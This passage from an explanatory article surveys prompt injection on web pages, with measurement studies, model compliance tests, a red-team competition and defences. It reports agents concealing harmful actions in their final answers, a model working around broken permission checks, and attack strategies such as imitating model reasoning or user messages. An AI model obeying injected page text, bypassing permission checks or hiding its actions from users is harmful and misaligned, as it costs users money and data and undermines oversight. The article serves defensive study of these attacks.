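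The definition of "visible" probably matters more. Khodayari and colleagues treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Pale grey letters on white would therefore count as hidden, even though most people can read them. The hidden group also includes 1,802 instructions outside the viewport (the part of a page that fits in the browser window), which appears to include text that a visitor would see after scrolling down. Unit 42, by contrast, counted the footer of the fake betting site as visible. If all 1,802 were ordinary text further down the page, the visible share outside headers would rise from 3% to 27%. The true figure must be lower, because page authors often hid the same text in several ways at once.

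The results also depend on the search phrases. A search for orders to ignore earlier instructions would probably miss the betting site's footer, which names the site to trust. A model can pick that up without any such order. The choice of phrases also weakens one of Khodayari and colleagues' main findings, that 99% of instructions try to override the model's task. Many of their search phrases were override commands, so a high share was almost guaranteed.

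Estimates of how common these pages are depend on what people count, and HTTP headers show this most clearly. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, and found 7,959 sites with a header addressed to AI systems. Of these, 7,271 sent pointers to other resources, such as an "llms.txt" file (a guide to the site written for models). Only 30 sites sent what Andrews counted as injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

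| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews, a tenth of one Common Crawl edition | Any header addressed to an AI system | 7,959 sites |
| Khodayari and colleagues, Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan | A header containing one of the search phrases | About 1,640 hosts |
| Khodayari and colleagues, Common Crawl only | The same | At most 179 hosts |
| Andrews, a tenth of one Common Crawl edition | An injection attempt | 30 sites |
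| Andrews, a tenth of one Common Crawl edition | An injection attempt other than a prank | 8 sites |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute every header to the site's operator and found operators' instructions on 179 Common Crawl hosts, which gives the limit of 179. Andrews's sample was less than a fifth as large, so 30 sites is roughly in line with that limit. Nearly all of the difference between 1,640 and 30 therefore comes from Censys and Shodan, which find machines by scanning internet addresses and can reach servers that no page links to.

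A pointer influences what an agent does next, and a hostile site could use one to lead the agent to a dangerous page. But a pointer is not in itself an attack, just as a link is not in itself phishing. The llms.txt files look mostly harmless so far. In a follow-up a week later, Signals Corps read the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

### What scans wrongly count

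People who write about prompt injection quote examples of it, so a simple search mostly finds articles on the subject. In Google's early experiments, most detections were research papers, educational posts and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches. They accepted every match in a header without review because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there, so the rejection rate for text elsewhere on the page was about 70%.

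Many of these searches would flag Unit 42's own article, because the image description of one screenshot, which visitors normally cannot see, repeats the cabbage instruction in full. A program that checked only for known phrases and visibility would record Palo Alto Networks' website as hosting a hidden attack, though a human reviewer would recognise the text as a quotation.

The article's opening notice to AI agents is harder to classify. It is a real instruction, meant to change what a model does. It would meet Khodayari and colleagues' test, which requires only that the text function as an instruction to an automated system. Google would probably classify it as helpful guidance. Researchers could reasonably count the notice as an injected instruction, but should not count it as an attack.

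Header names can also cause false positives. Andrews found 1,709 sites whose headers matched AI-related keywords but were not meant for AI systems, and calculated that a detector relying on names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 of them. Khodayari and colleagues accepted header matches automatically, but they searched for whole phrases, which should have led to far fewer mistakes.

### What scans miss

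Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss instructions that are reworded, encoded or in languages other than English, and it did not cover text inside images. Strings tuned by an algorithm may contain no recognisable phrase, so a keyword search is poorly suited to finding them. The low sophistication that Google reports is therefore a result of both how it searched and what people write.

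Some evidence suggests that other wordings are in use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections, includes fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override a user's preferences. Its creators added these types because they often saw them on live websites, and all three can be written without a stock phrase. In 24.4% of the benchmark's page pairs, the injection is in a language that the surrounding page doesn't use. Most often it is in English on a page in another language, so an English phrase list could still catch it, but a scan of only English pages would miss it. The 24.4% figure applies to the benchmark, not to the web as a whole.

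An archive also contains only what a site sent to the archive's crawler. A malicious operator could show instructions to particular AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Andrews found that 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Those 136 sites could tell the crawler apart from a person, though this does not mean that they sent it different content.

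## Whether the instructions work, and what that means for AI agents

Unit 42 did not report testing its pages on any model. Khodayari and colleagues ran the closest test. They took 100 differently worded instructions from their collection, along with a page that carried each one, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to check whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

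| Page representation | Model complied | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models complied in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. Fifty of those runs came from the three smallest models, which complied 8% of the time on plain text. The other groups complied between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time on plain text. The two closed-source models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, complied in 5 of their 800 runs across all four representations.

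An agent that read random web pages as plain text would come across about eight pages with such instructions per million. At a compliance rate of 3.9%, it would obey roughly once every three million pages. The estimate is crude because the test counted each wording once, however many sites had copied it, and agents do not browse at random. Still, it suggests that scattered pranks and protests are a minor risk to any one agent.

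### Why plain text is the riskiest form

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher compliance on plain text to the loss of markup. HTML contains signs that a hidden sentence is not part of the article, such as comment marks or a styling rule that conceals the block, and a snapshot also records some of the page's structure. Stripping the markup removes these signs, so the hidden sentence reads like any other line of the page.

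The explanation is plausible, but the test did not rule out others. HTML and raw responses are also much longer, and a single sentence may have less influence in a long file. Plain text and snapshots also leave out some kinds of hidden text, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model in those forms. The compliance rate for instructions that a model did receive as plain text may therefore be higher than 3.9%, but the researchers do not report how many were received.

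The low rates also partly reflect failed runs. Many HTML files and raw responses exceeded the amount of text a model can take in at once, especially for small models, and the resulting errors counted as non-compliance even though they don't show that the model resisted the instructions. But leaving out failed runs raises the compliance rate only from 1.1% to 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses, still far below the rate for plain text.

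The closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German or by returning the requested output along with a warning about the page. A developer therefore can't treat a warning as proof that the instruction failed.

This test measured only how models summarise pages. A model that returns random numbers instead of a summary might still refuse to make a payment, and one that summarises correctly might follow hidden instructions during a longer task with tools. Khodayari and colleagues say susceptibility in such settings could be higher or lower.

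### Two tests on live pages

Saxton used a fake council page for a small test of a system that could take actions. The page contained six hidden instructions to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell Saxton that a £52 bin subscription was free. Four of them, including the one about the price, remained after text extraction.

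Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three answers gave the correct price and listed the four instructions as untrusted text. Saxton checked the system afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

That check was necessary because an assistant can misreport what it did. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs for the same reason. It gave twelve consumer assistants a link to a live page with a hidden instruction. One assistant obeyed and three warned the user. Both tests are too small to give a general rate, but their results fit those of the larger one, where compliance was uncommon and warnings were often missing.

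### Agents under deliberate attack

Few people who put instructions on web pages know which agent will read them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the attackers did know. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models, most of them released in 2025. The models worked as agents that called tools, edited code or operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that concealed it.

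The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone writing a web page usually has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, the concealment rule lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also met the conditions for the final answer. The excluded cases can still do harm, since a user who learns from the final answer that the agent paid a stranger has already lost the money.

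A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Participants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady pace. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time when the organisers reran them on other models. An attacker could therefore develop an instruction against one strong model and have a good chance of success against another.

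The most effective strategy was text that imitated the model's reasoning, followed by attempts to suppress the model's doubts, and then promises of reward or threats of punishment. The last two strategies resemble the social engineering that Unit 42 saw on most of its pages, so instructions on a page have some chance of working without elaborate encoding.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes large gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% on a test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. The 2.0% rate does not mean Opus 5 does worse than Opus 4.5, whose 0.5% rate counts single attempts in a different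 test.

In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The tests used Anthropic's own software, so another company's agent built on the same model could be less secure. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

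*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports two of OpenAI's own scores, 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The failure rate is thus about 0.01% when the hostile text comes straight from the user and nearly 3% when it comes from outside content. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent cannot simply ignore a page it needs for its task.

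The security company PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including one of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor knew of no other benchmark in which an attack on that model had succeeded. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

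These scores depend heavily on the attacks in each test. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones. In the same month as the Opus 5 card, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One target was Claude for Chrome.

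### The defences Unit 42 names

Unit 42 names four defences and recommends using several layers. The simplest is spotlighting, which marks page text before the model receives it. A developer might insert a special character between all the words of a page and tell the model never to follow instructions in marked text. The marking shows the model where the page begins and ends, but the rule is also just text, and the model may not follow it.

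The second is to train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer first, the user next and page text last. Because the model learns this ranking from examples, it doesn't always follow it, and an attack can get around it, for example by disguising page text as coming from a higher-ranked source. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, those that imitated user messages, or the markers that separate one speaker from another, worked about 30% of the time.

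In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the results. This helps most against attacks that resemble the training examples. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, yet it was in the generally weaker group of models in the competition. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

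The fourth defence limits what hidden instructions can do once they get past the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent research has converged on enforcing security outside the model. In one such design, a model plans the steps from the user's request before it receives any page text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns only the facts the plan needs, such as a price. Ordinary code then carries out the plan. A hidden instruction can still make the price wrong, but it cannot add a payment to the plan.

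This works poorly when the page is supposed to determine the agent's next step. A coding agent that installs a software library has to follow the library's documentation, and a scammer took advantage of that with the fake documentation that Zscaler found.

Saxton's system has a simpler barrier. Only one part of the system may read web pages, and that part has read-only tools. Before every tool call, a small program outside the model checks whether the run has already read a page and, if so, cancels any call that would write, send or run something. Saxton calls the model's refusal to follow hidden instructions "a behaviour, not a control" and does not rely on it.

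The barrier had nothing to block in the test, but it would have stopped three of the four instructions that reached the model. It could not have stopped the fourth, the false claim about the price, because any system that answers questions has to send the user an answer. Developers also have to keep such a barrier working. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task.

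Unit 42 also calls for detectors that look beyond fixed phrases and judge an instruction's intent and visibility. Visibility is a useful clue, but visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's telemetry, and many sites hide harmless text, such as the contents of closed menus. Intent is often unclear, and an agent should ignore these instructions whether they are pranks or attempts at theft.

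A language model could make these judgements better than a list of phrases, but it would also have to read the hostile text, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that such a detector may be susceptible to injection too. Unit 42's report doesn't give figures for how many injections Palo Alto Networks' products catch or how many harmless pages they block.

### What one page can do to different systems

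If a chatbot only summarises the running shoe page from Unit 42's report, the worst result is probably a misleading summary, but if an agent with a saved payment card follows the page's instructions, the user pays $45. If a system that reviews shop listings follows similar text, it may approve a bad listing that many people then see.

An agent in a browser can also reach the other sites where its user is logged in. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). In such a browser, an instruction on a shoe shop's page might expose the user's email.

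Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to compare running shoes under $60 and report back. The agent has access to a saved card. One shop's page contains an off-screen instruction for agents to buy its $45 pair immediately, and the model follows it.

If the user does not have to confirm the purchase, the agent's software fills in the card details and places the order. A $60 spending limit does not block the order, because the shoes cost less. If the agent's final answer leaves out the purchase, the user may not notice until the card statement arrives.

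With a confirmation step, the software pauses before payment and shows the shop, the item and the total. The user asked only for a comparison, so the request to pay is plainly wrong, and the user can decline it. If 1,000 agents read the page and 2% obeyed, the design without confirmation would lead to 20 unwanted purchases totaling $900. With confirmation, the loss would depend on how many of those 20 users approved the payment without reading the request.

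The software has to enforce this pause, because hidden text can override an instruction telling the model to ask before buying. It also has to take the details in the confirmation message from the checkout itself, because hidden text can influence a message that a model writes.

Confirmation helps less if the user did ask the agent to buy shoes. Hidden text could then steer the agent towards one shop, and the user would see a plausible pair at a plausible price. A programmer might likewise approve a $3 payment for a licence key that is missing, according to the documentation. Saxton's barrier would prevent both payments, but also every legitimate purchase, because the agent has to read a shop's page before buying anything there. A shopping agent needs a narrower rule, such as permission to make one payment to a shop the user has chosen.

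An automated ad reviewer has no shopper to ask, so its operator can use ordinary code to check ads for hidden text addressed to an AI system and send any ad that contains it to a human reviewer, regardless of the model's verdict.
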